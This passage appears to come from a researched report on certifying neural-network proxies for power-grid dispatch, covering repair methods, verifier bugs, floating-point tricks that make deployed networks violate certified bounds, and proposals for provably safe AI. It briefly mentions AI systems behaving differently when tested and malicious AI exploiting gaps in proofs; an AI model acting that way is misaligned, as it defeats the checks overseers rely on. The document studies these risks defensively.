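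A second repair handles reserves, the spare capacity that operators keep for emergencies. Suppose two 100 MW plants can each offer up to 50 MW of reserve, demand is 110 MW, and the operator needs 80 MW of reserve. If the network assigns 15 MW to the first plant and 95 MW to the second, the second can offer only 5 MW, so total reserve is 55 MW. Shifting 25 MW of production to the first plant provides the missing reserve while keeping total production equal to demand. This repair succeeds whenever a feasible dispatch exists, so if it fails, the problem is infeasible.

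The table compares how long the proportional repair and projection take to enforce the same constraints, power balance and generator limits. The last column gives the time a commercial solver took to solve the whole problem, including cost and line limits.

| Buses | Proportional repair (microseconds) | Projection (milliseconds) | Full solution (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 12 |
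| 1,354 | 0.55 | 1.41 | 52 |
| 6,470 | 1.40 | 3.75 | 364 |
| 9,241 | 2.37 | 6.90 | 914 |
| 30,000 | 5.67 | 17.87 | 4,567 |

The repair works best if the network trains with it in place. On the 9,241-bus grid, adding it after training left an average cost gap of 3.2%, including penalties for overloaded lines. Training with it reduced the gap to 0.32%. Projection after training gave nearly the same result as the repair, so its extra computation made little difference.

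Methods that guarantee feasibility by design can also produce expensive dispatches. Chen and colleagues tested a *gauge mapping*, which stretches a simple box of possible outputs to fit the feasible set exactly. It requires convex constraints and a known interior point for every input. All its dispatches met the hard constraints, but their average cost gaps were 32% to 53% because training got stuck in a poor solution.

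*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (Zhu, Xu and Sun, 2026) extends scaling to nonconvex power-flow equations. Its networks control solar plants on local distribution grids. Before operation, an optimizer uses a convex restriction to find a linear formula that gives a safe point for any loads and sunlight within a chosen range. During operation, the method repeatedly halves the distance between the safe point and the network's prediction, keeping only points that pass a feasibility check. The final point is therefore feasible even if the feasible set has holes, although the search may miss a better point on the far side of a hole.

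On a 129-bus grid, a network trained with penalties produced feasible outputs in 69% of test cases, and the repair raised this to 100%. The repair took 7 milliseconds, compared with 159 for projection, and the average cost gap was 3.7% instead of 3.4%. But the formula for the safe points requires a tree-shaped grid, so it doesn't apply to transmission grids, which contain loops.

### Leaving room for error during training

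*Preventive training*, the method of training on tightened limits, aims to make repairs unnecessary. In *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues begin by calculating how far they can tighten the limits without making any load in the domain unsolvable. If a dispatch puts a value $g_j$ on a quantity with limit $e_j$, the largest uniform tightening is

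$$\Delta = \min_{\text{loads}}\ \max_{\text{dispatch}}\ \min_j\ \frac{e_j - g_j}{|e_j|}$$

For each load, this calculation finds the dispatch that leaves the most room at its tightest limit. It then selects the load for which that room is smallest.

We consider only the line limit on the toy grid, at a load of 90 MW. If plant B can produce 45 MW, an even split puts 45 MW on a line that can carry 50 MW, which leaves 10% of the line's capacity free. If B can produce only 30 MW, A has to produce 60 MW and the line carries its full 50 MW. Then $\Delta$ is zero and the method can't work, although a perfect dispatch exists.

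Next, the researchers look for a network large enough that its worst-case violation of the tightened limits is smaller than $\Delta$. They use the same binary-variable encoding as exact verifiers, so preventive training still requires a worst-case proof. Finally, they search for loads that cause violations and train on those too, which lowers costs while keeping the guarantee. On grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses, every test dispatch was feasible, and the average cost was within 0.19% of the optimum. The networks were up to 228 times faster than a conventional solver.

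The guarantee depends on whether the constraints are linear. If they are, as in DC-OPF, a solver that stops early still provides valid bounds, so it does not overestimate $\Delta$ or underestimate the worst-case violation. If the constraints are convex but nonlinear, these calculations become nonconvex, and a solver that stops at a local optimum can make either error. The limits might then be too tight for some loads, or the network might be too small. Zhao and colleagues leave AC-OPF to future work.

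Chen and colleagues add two practical objections. Training for the 300-bus grid took more than a week, which is far too slow for a grid that changes every hour. And if a quantity's upper and lower limits are equal, they cannot be tightened.

### Proxies that certify their own cost

Repairs can make a dispatch feasible without making it cheap. In October 2025, Klamkin and colleagues added a check on cost by training two networks. One predicts a dispatch, which the proportional repair then corrects. The other is a dual proxy, which provides a valid lower bound on the optimal cost. The pipeline then computes

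$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{cost of the dispatch} - \text{lower bound}}{\text{lower bound}}$$

If the gap is below a threshold the operator chose, the pipeline returns the dispatch. Otherwise, it discards the prediction and calls a conventional solver. With a threshold of 1%, every dispatch it returns is guaranteed to cost at most 1% more than the optimum, and nobody needs to know the optimum or prove anything about the networks.

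The best dispatch on the toy grid costs 2,400 dollars an hour. Suppose the first network proposes 57 MW from A and 33 MW from B, which costs 2,460 dollars. If the second network gives a perfect lower bound of 2,400 dollars, the gap is 2.5%, so a 2% threshold sends the load to the solver. With a looser bound of 2,300 dollars, even the best dispatch would have a gap of 4.3%, and the load would go to the solver unnecessarily. But a loose bound can't let through a dispatch that costs over 2% more than the best one.

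Both networks train by minimizing the gap, so they don't need solved examples. Klamkin and colleagues also tried minimizing only the part of each gap above 1%, because smaller gaps don't trigger the solver when the threshold is 1%. Each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and training the pair took 28 to 70 minutes.

The researchers tested the method on 240,000 dispatch problems for each of three grids, enough to simulate every hour of a day under 10,000 scenarios. The table shows how many times faster the method was than the solver alone. They calculated the solver's time as if 24 processors had shared the work perfectly, and ran the networks on one high-end graphics processor.

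| Buses | Training objective | Threshold 0.5% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | Average gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 | Gap above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | Average gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 | Gap above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | Average gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 | Gap above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

On the smallest grid, training for a 1% threshold tripled the speed-up at that threshold but nearly eliminated it at 0.5%. An operator who later wanted a stricter guarantee would need to retrain the networks.

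Klamkin and colleagues don't report how often the solver had to take over, but we can estimate it roughly from the timings. With a speed-up of 388, the whole process took 1/388, or 0.26%, of the time the solver would take alone. If rejected cases take at least as long to solve as the average case, at most about 0.26% of all cases went to the solver, or roughly 620 out of 240,000. For the other two grids, the same calculation gives at most 0.06% and 0.11% at the 1% threshold. With the speed-up of 1.9, however, the solver could have handled about half of the cases.

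Line limits are soft here too, so the only safeguard against overloads is the penalty they add to the cost. On a small grid, the cost check catches them easily. At a penalty of 1,500 dollars per megawatt, which Chen and colleagues took from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, the toy dispatch of 63 and 27 MW costs 3,840 dollars and has a gap of 60%. On a grid where the best dispatch costs a million dollars an hour, a 2% threshold allows 20,000 dollars of extra cost, so a dispatch can pass with an overload of 13 MW, or more if the overload makes generation cheaper. An operator who wants firm line limits has to check the flows separately.

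### Why AC-OPF is harder to repair

The proportional repair relies on production equaling demand, which isn't true once lines lose power. The single line from earlier loses $0.0002p^2$ MW when its plant produces $p$ MW, so the plant has to produce 100 MW to serve a load of 98 MW. If the network predicts 90 MW, only 88.4 MW arrives, and the load is 9.6 MW short. Raising output by 9.6 MW also raises the losses, so the load is still about 0.4 MW short. Repeating the correction soon closes the gap for this load. But the line can't deliver more than 1,250 MW, however much the plant produces, and for a larger load the corrections would grow without end.

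On a full grid, correcting one quantity changes all the others. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) describes problems with the usual repairs. Proportional balancing doesn't work well because of power losses. Completion needs a power-flow solver, which may diverge, and often does on large grids when an untrained network produces implausible settings. Projection needs a nonlinear solver, which can stop at a local optimum or fail to find a feasible point even when one exists, because the feasible set is nonconvex.

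Their own method projects every prediction during training, so that the network learns to make predictions that need less correction. On grids of 118 and 9,241 buses, projection still produced feasible dispatches faster than solving the original problem did. A version that replaces projection with a power-flow calculation was 40 times faster than a conventional solver, but its average constraint violations were on the order of $10^{-4}$.

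*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) uses the power-flow solver both to check a predicted dispatch and to correct it. The solver calculates the voltages and flows that the dispatch would produce. If any of them break a limit, the method computes how the total violation depends on each generator setting, then makes the smallest change to the settings that would eliminate the violation if the relationship were linear. The method repeats this until the dispatch passes the check, the solver diverges, or it has used 40 calculations.

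The test covered three kinds of network on a 14-bus grid, with 1,000 cases for each set of conditions. All the networks had been trained only on loads within 10% of normal. The table shows the percentage of dispatches that were feasible before correction.

| Conditions | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Extreme weather | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Light load | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
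| Load shifted between regions | 50.9 | 7.5 | 99.5 |
| Heavy load | 79.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Correction raised every figure to 100%. The whole process took 64 to 70 milliseconds on average, compared with 220 for the reference solver. This is encouraging, but a 14-bus grid is very small, and Afrin and Ardakanian do not claim that the corrections converge in general. Their rule for choosing the step has a convergence guarantee only for convex problems.

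The final check is still reliable. It tests each dispatch against the full AC equations, so the pipeline won't label an infeasible dispatch as feasible, apart from violations within small numerical tolerances. But the pipeline isn't guaranteed to return a dispatch.

### When many dispatches need the solver

A pipeline that can reject its own output needs a fallback that finishes in time. This is not much of a problem for ordinary real-time dispatch. *Synergizing Machine Learning and Optimization* (Chen, 2024) reports an average solve time of 16 seconds on a model of the French grid, with longer times under heavy load and congestion. An operator who dispatches every five minutes could reject every prediction and still solve each problem in time, which also makes the proxy less valuable in this setting.

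The fast proxies matter more for risk analysis, where redoing rejected dispatches can take hours. Van Hentenryck estimates that a solver needs about 15 minutes to simulate one day, with a dispatch every five minutes, while a proxy needs about 5 seconds. A thousand such simulations would take a solver 250 hours. If 0.26% of the proxy's dispatches are rejected, the solver needs about 39 minutes to redo them, or less than two minutes when 24 machines share the work. If all of them are rejected, even 24 machines need more than ten hours, which is too long for the analysis to be useful.

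Rejections are likely to cluster, because the same change in conditions affects many dispatches. In Afrin and Ardakanian's tests, two of the three networks went from almost never failing to failing every time in extreme weather. Chen's dissertation also notes that unfamiliar combinations of running plants reduce accuracy, and one such combination may last for an hour or more. An operator therefore has to plan solver capacity for the worst hour, when the solver is also likely to be slower, rather than for the average rejection rate.

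A solver can sometimes finish sooner by starting from a rejected prediction. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made solvers 2 to 25 times faster. But *Not All Warm Starts Help* (2026) explains that a partial starting point for AC-OPF can be infeasible or badly placed for the solver's method. Adding multipliers to an incomplete set of variables can also make the starting point inconsistent. An operator shouldn't count on rejected predictions to make up for a shortage of computing power.

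### Proof in advance or a check on each output

Checking each output takes much less computation than verifying the network, and is usually more precise. After five hours of computation, Nellikkath and colleagues had a very loose bound on the power imbalance for their 2,869-bus grid. The proportional repair eliminates such an imbalance in about a microsecond. It works for a network of any size, for loads outside the training range, and after any amount of retraining, as long as the generators have enough capacity.

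Proof in advance is more useful than a runtime check when there is no time for a fallback or no safe one. Venzke and colleagues proved that their neural network for a 57-bus grid never overloads a line for any load in the domain, so an operator would know before using it that no such load will trigger a fallback for that reason. A runtime check can't give that assurance because it finds each failure only when it happens.

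An operator could also combine the two approaches, relying on a proof for ordinary loads and checking outputs individually outside that range. Verification-informed training could also help by producing outputs that need smaller repairs and are rejected less often. Some proposals for safer AI also combine a proof with a runtime gatekeeper. Neither approach protects against violations of a limit that is missing from the specification.

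Checking one output at a time can also miss that an acceptable dispatch leaves the grid unable to meet later demand. At a load of 75 MW on the toy grid, plant A can supply everything and the line to C is exactly full, so the dispatch passes. If demand rises to 90 MW five minutes later, plant B has to produce at least 30 MW. But if B can add only 10 MW every five minutes, there is no acceptable dispatch for even the fallback solver to find. B needed to be running at 20 MW or more already, which a check of the first dispatch alone doesn't require.

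## Can a reported guarantee be wrong?

A certified bound can be false even when the grid's equations are exactly right. The encoding may not match the neural network, the solver works to a finite tolerance, and the verifier's code may contain bugs. Most proofs also assume an idealized network and ignore the rounding in the software an operator runs. Any of these can put the reported bound below the real worst case.

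### Fixing neurons from samples

The shortcut in the 2020 encoding for DC-OPF could make a reported guarantee wrong. Venzke and colleagues fixed every neuron that was always on or always off in their 100,000 samples. On average, they fixed 17.1% of the neurons as on and 39.4% as off, which left about 65 of the 150 for the solver to determine.

They credit the idea to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). But that paper calls a ReLU stable only if the ReLU's input keeps the same sign for every allowed input to the network. Samples alone can't establish this, and the paper uses upper and lower bounds instead.

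Consider again the line with a limit of 80 MW and the 99 customers behind it. Suppose the network that sets the local generator's output $g$ has a second neuron:

$$g = \max(0,\ 0.9d - 71) - 0.5\max(0,\ d - 90)$$

The second neuron is off until the load $d$ reaches 90 MW, and above that it wrongly reduces local output. At a load of 100 MW, the local generator produces 14 MW and the line carries 86 MW, a 6 MW overload. If the customers' demands vary independently, the highest total in 100,000 samples is around 85 MW, so the second neuron is off in all of them.

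The false result depends on how the software fixes the neuron. If it sets the binary variable to zero and keeps the other inequalities, one of them forces the neuron's input to be zero or negative. That excludes every total load above 90 MW, so the solver falsely reports a proof that no overload is possible. If the software deletes the neuron instead, the solver searches the whole domain but analyzes a different network, and it reports a worst case of 1 MW. Taking more samples would hardly help, because total loads above 90 MW are very improbable.

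One calculation per fixed neuron closes the gap. For a neuron fixed as off, a solver finds the largest input it can receive anywhere in the domain. If that maximum is zero or less, the neuron is always off. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) describes this test and warns that it doesn't scale to large networks, but 150 neurons are few enough. In the first layer, the test needs only arithmetic, because each neuron's input is a linear function of the loads.

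Venzke and colleagues don't describe such a test. They did solve very similar problems to tighten the bounds on each neuron, which took 3.4 minutes per network on average. However, if those problems already included the fixed neurons, any error would carry over to the tightened bounds. The code may include a check that the paper doesn't mention. The code is public, in a 3 GB archive called *Supplementary Data and Code for "Learning Optimal Power Flow"* (2020), so anyone can look for a check or run the test.

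The paper's main finding probably doesn't depend on the shortcut. For each large violation, the solver also returns the load pattern that causes it, and running the real network on that pattern would show whether the violation is genuine. The certificate that no load overloads a line on the 57-bus grid is most at risk, because it comes with no load pattern to test. The follow-up study, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, gives every ReLU a binary variable and doesn't mention fixing any from data, although it reports using the 2020 method. It also found worst-case violations of hundreds of megawatts.

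### Solver tolerances

Mixed-integer solvers do approximate arithmetic too. A solver typically accepts a binary variable as zero if it is within 0.00001 of zero. This error is harmless unless the encoding multiplies the variable by a large constant. Venzke and colleagues used constants of 100,000 in their conditions for an optimal dispatch, and 0.00001 times 100,000 is 1, so a condition that should hold exactly could be off by a whole unit.

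They guarded against this by checking, after each solve, that the conditions held and that the constants weren't restricting the solution. The check is sound for the returned solution, but it can't show that the solver correctly discarded the others.

Tolerances also caused trouble in the annual verification competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample even if it missed the stated constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the property being checked. The original one-neuron network never puts more than 81 MW on the line, so the property that the flow stays below 81.00005 MW is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the load of 100 MW would count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organizers would have to mark both correct.

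Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but the result doesn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so results very close to the boundary may still differ on another machine.

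### Bugs in the verifiers

In 2023, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, which are image classifiers. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show why such errors are hard to notice. None of the competing tools had found a counterexample to any problem in the set, so no other result contradicted Marabou's.

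Results on the same set were lopsided again in 2026, when a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. Its proofs may all be correct, but the competition has no way to confirm this, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

Zhou and colleagues deal with this by building problems with known answers. They pick a point close to an ordinary input and train a network to misclassify it but classify everything else nearby correctly, two goals that conflict. If the network scores the wrong label too far above the right one at the chosen point, a gradient search finds the point easily, so the researchers limit that gap. They also keep training on difficult inputs from several recent rounds, because otherwise the network loses its resistance to the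 older ones. Finally, they discard every case in which a stronger search finds the chosen point.

The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false. A verifier that reports a proof of a property with one of these counterexamples must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

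Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for their AC-OPF certificates, and Nellikkath and colleagues used it to bound individual neurons. The bugs don't show that any of those results is wrong. But the benchmark's test networks are classifiers, so a verifier could pass every test and still mishandle the products of voltage and current in AC-OPF.

The 2026 competition gives an idea of how common errors are. Its main track had 3,373 problems, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result:

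| Tool | Correct results | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These counts overstate the number of false proofs because they also include invalid or missing counterexamples. For instance, Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox is unsound by design, since it infers safety when a search finds no violation. The five tools with no incorrect results include Vibecheck, the one written with an AI coding agent.

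A tool earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one. On a set of problems about sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave correct results for 89% but still finished with a negative score because of 86 errors. The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems. The team's tool gave 59 correct results and one incorrect result, which dropped it to second place on that set.

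On the AC-OPF problems, only Agate gave incorrect results, which is mildly reassuring about the 62 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. But a false proof could have gone unnoticed, because the set favors properties that a simple search can't easily refute.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, single precision, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent 16,777,216, which is $2^{24}$, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in this format therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1. Doing the subtraction before the addition gives the correct answer, 1.

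So the order of the additions can change the result. That order depends on the hardware and software, and it can differ between runs when many processors share the work.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier's bounds can correctly contain a network's exact output and still exclude the output the deployed network computes. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve this, because the bounds still apply to a different function from the one the operator runs.

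They also show how an attacker could exploit the difference. The one-neuron network can illustrate the idea. Let $h$ be the result of computing $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right, and change the neuron's input to

$$z = 0.9d - 71 - 100(1 - h)$$

In exact arithmetic, or in the 64-bit format (double precision), $h$ is 1 and the worst overload is still 1 MW. In single precision, $h$ is 0 and the neuron never turns on, so the local generator stays off and the overload is 20 MW at a load of 100 MW. A verifier that uses double precision would certify the network without finding this problem.

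Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested gave bounds that the deployed networks violated. An attacker could build such networks deliberately, but the results don't suggest that ordinary training produces them.

Murray (2026) measured both situations in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The study uses a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and that other researchers had formally proved correct. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast one label's lead over the others in a classifier's scores can change as the input changes. If the lead is large enough, every input within a chosen distance gets the same label.

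Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary images found no errors at the usual distances for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then added a constant of one million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. These steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the large numbers cause rounding errors. The first classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. The search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the other two classifiers.

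To fix this, Murray bounds the rounding error separately, over every input within the chosen distance. An input is certified only if the classifier's preference for its label exceeds the limit from the exact calculation plus this rounding bound. This certifies somewhat fewer inputs, but the reduction was small for every model except one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The check takes milliseconds per input. It covers classifiers with fully connected layers, so using it for a grid proxy would require adapting it to limits on power and voltage.

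Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% of the pieces and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools also couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

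### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because it is a single input. If a verifier reports that a load of 98 MW causes an overload of 0.8 MW, anyone can confirm it by running the neural network once on that load. A claim of safety covers infinitely many loads, and the verifier usually returns only the word "verified". An operator who relies on that result has to trust the whole program, including its optimizations and the solvers it calls.

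A *proof certificate*, a record of the proof's steps that the verifier outputs with its answer, would let a separate program check the claim. To prove that the original one-neuron network never puts more than 81 MW on the line, the certificate could list the two cases from β-CROWN's proof. When the neuron is on, the flow is at most 81 MW. When it is off, the flow is at most $d - \tfrac{10}{9}(0.9d - 71)$, or about 78.9 MW.

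The checker confirms that the two cases cover every load, that the multiplier $\tfrac{10}{9}$ isn't negative, and, using exact fractions, that the arithmetic is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multiplier. If a bug had produced a multiplier of zero, the second bound would be 100 MW and the checker would reject the certificate. The verifier can be millions of lines of fast, untrustworthy code, as long as the checker is small enough for people to review or to prove correct.

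A certificate would also expose the shortcut with fixed neurons. Treating the neuron $\max(0, d - 90)$ as always off would require a proof that the load $d$ never exceeds 90 MW, which is impossible when the load can reach 100 MW.

Some verifiers already produce proofs that other programs can check, but Zhou and colleagues note that this approach works only with a specific verifier and can't test most of the others. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require a proof for every claim of safety. One difficulty is that a proof has to include every case the verifier considered, which can be an enormous number for a hard problem.

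A checker that uses exact arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network, unless the certificate includes a bound on the rounding error, as in Murray's method. Murray proved the theory behind this method with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issued the certificates in the experiments has no such proof.

### What a safety margin can cover

Engineers could leave a margin between the limit they certify and the real one, and a small margin is probably enough to cover rounding errors. Near 1,000 MW, neighboring single-precision numbers are about 0.00006 MW apart, so errors that grew a thousandfold through the network would be about 0.06 MW. Giraud and colleagues' low-reactance line magnifies voltage errors about 5,000 times, but rounding a voltage near 1 pu would change its power flow by only about 0.03 MW. A 1% margin on an 80 MW line is 0.8 MW, more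 than ten times either error.

These estimates assume a normally trained network, and large values that cancel would invalidate them. An operator who wants a guarantee therefore needs a proven bound on the rounding error and some assurance that nobody has tampered with the weights.

Margins offer much less protection against a wrong encoding or a bug in the verifier, because nothing limits the size of those errors. In the example with the second neuron, the solver missed a 6 MW overload on an 80 MW line. Operators also need their margins to cover errors in the physical model and in forecasts, so they can't count on the same spare capacity to cover a wrong guarantee as well.

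Rounding hardly matters for most of the bounds published so far. A network that can exceed a generator's limit by hundreds of megawatts is unacceptable even if rounding makes that figure slightly wrong. False proofs are most dangerous when the reported violation is zero, because an operator might then drop other safeguards. A runtime check is worth keeping even then. It takes little computation and tests the dispatch that the deployed network produced, so it can catch an overload whether the error was in the encoding, the verifier or the arithmetic.

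## How do proposals for formally verified AI use the same parts?

The grid proofs all combine a trained network, equations for the grid, a list of limits and a program that searches for the worst case. Several proposals for making AI systems safe, including systems far more general than a dispatch tool, use the same four parts under other names. The proposals require more of each part than the grid work has achieved so far.

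### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, revised 2017) applies the standard approach of formal verification to AI. It defines "verified AI" as systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system $S$, a model of its environment $E$, and a property $\Phi$. It determines whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$ and, if not, usually gives a counterexample.

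The one-neuron network fits this recipe. $S$ is the network that sets the local generator's output, $E$ allows any load from 60 to 100 MW, and $\Phi$ is the requirement that the line carry at most 80 MW. The answer is "no", with a load of 100 MW as the counterexample.

Engineers routinely use this method on computer chips, where they know exactly what the circuit is and what signals can reach it. Seshia and colleagues list five reasons why AI is harder, mostly with examples from self-driving cars. The grid avoids some of these difficulties but not others:

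| Challenge | Why it is hard for AI in general | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling the environment | In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables | The inputs are a known list of loads |
| Writing the specification | Nobody can state exactly what counts as recognizing a pedestrian | The limits are equations |
| Modeling a system that learns | Networks are complicated and may keep changing | The networks are small and fixed, but retraining requires a new proof |
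| Computing the answer | Large systems need scalable methods that return quantities, not only yes or no | Verifiers return bounds in megawatts, often loose ones on large grids |
| Building systems that are correct by design | No theory explains how to combine learned and ordinary components | Repair steps do this for some constraints |

One remedy in these proposals is to specify the behavior of the whole system instead of the learned part. For example, a car can be required to keep a minimum distance from every object without any requirement on how its vision network labels images. The grid specifications likewise limit the flow that a dispatch causes, so a network can satisfy them even if its dispatch is far from the solver's.

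Seshia and colleagues also recommend finding assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property and that the system can monitor while it runs. For a grid proxy, these would include the assumptions that every load is inside the operating domain and every line in the model is in service. Weaker assumptions let the guarantee cover more situations, but an environment model that allows too much can produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Grid researchers face this trade-off when they let every load vary independently.

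### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several such research agendas together under one definition. Its 17 authors include Seshia and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in AI systems that are highly capable or control something dangerous. Testers may miss a serious failure, conditions change after deployment, and a system might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have to.

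The formal definition has four parts:

- A *policy* $\pi$ chooses an action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on everything the system has observed and done so far.
- A *world model* $m$ takes the state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes.
- A *safety specification* $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1.
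- A *verifier* $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that value. It may return a set of possible values instead of a single number.

A guaranteed safe AI system is the combination $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$, if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ is within a range chosen as acceptable. For example, $\psi$ could be the probability that nobody gets hurt, with 0.9999 as the lowest acceptable value.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty has no known probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. An operator may have good statistics on how often a line fails but no sensible estimate of how likely a cyberattack is. The model can then include both the case with an attack and the case without one, without assigning probabilities to them, and the guarantee has to hold in both.

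The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. It requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, preferably including too much rather than too little.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for a world model that may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is one in a million for a grid with a new dispatch every five minutes. The specification should then hold with probability at least 99.97% over a day, but only 90% over a year. Partly for this reason, they suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the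 world model is inaccurate and having a trustworthy backup that can take over, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply be switched off.

### The stronger case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They assume that some future AI systems will be malicious or used by malicious people, and that such systems will find any weakness a proof doesn't rule out. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could rely on a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

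Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for much simpler properties. Tegmark and Omohundro want to add hardware that runs only code with such a proof, and "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a physical action against formal rules before allowing it. For instance, to stop a terrorist from making a virus, the design software, the chips it runs on and the DNA synthesis machine would each require a proof of safety, so an attacker would have to get past all three.

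They also expect deployed programs to generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite those algorithms as code with a proof.

The toy grid is simple enough to try this. Its perfect proxy is a short rule. Below a load of 75 MW, plant A supplies everything. Above that, A produces $150 - d$ and B produces $2d - 150$. The line from A to C carries two thirds of A's output and one third of B's, so for loads from 75 to 150 MW its flow is

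$$\tfrac{2}{3}(150 - d) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2d - 150) = 50 \text{ MW}$$

Below 75 MW, the flow is $\tfrac{2}{3}d$, which is less than 50 MW. The power line therefore never exceeds its limit, and the whole proof takes two lines of text. The same calculation for the imperfect proxy, which bends at 76.5 MW, would give 51 MW, so the proof would fail and an engineer could see which number to correct. A network with hundreds of neurons may contain no such short rule, so the plan depends on how much of what networks learn can be rewritten as readable code.

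In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems' success rate at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When they also had to write the verified code, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. The program that checks the proofs is about 300 lines of Python. These rates measure how often code meets a given specification, not whether the specification was right.

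Klamkin and colleagues' grid pipeline already resembles proof-carrying output. It accepts a dispatch only with a lower bound on cost, and anyone can compare the dispatch's cost with that bound without trusting the neural networks that produced them. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly suggest requiring an opaque AI system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends.

### How the grid work fits the 2024 definition

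A learned proxy is a valid policy, though a very simple one. The definition allows a policy's actions to depend on the full history and to be random, but a proxy's dispatch is determined by the current loads alone.

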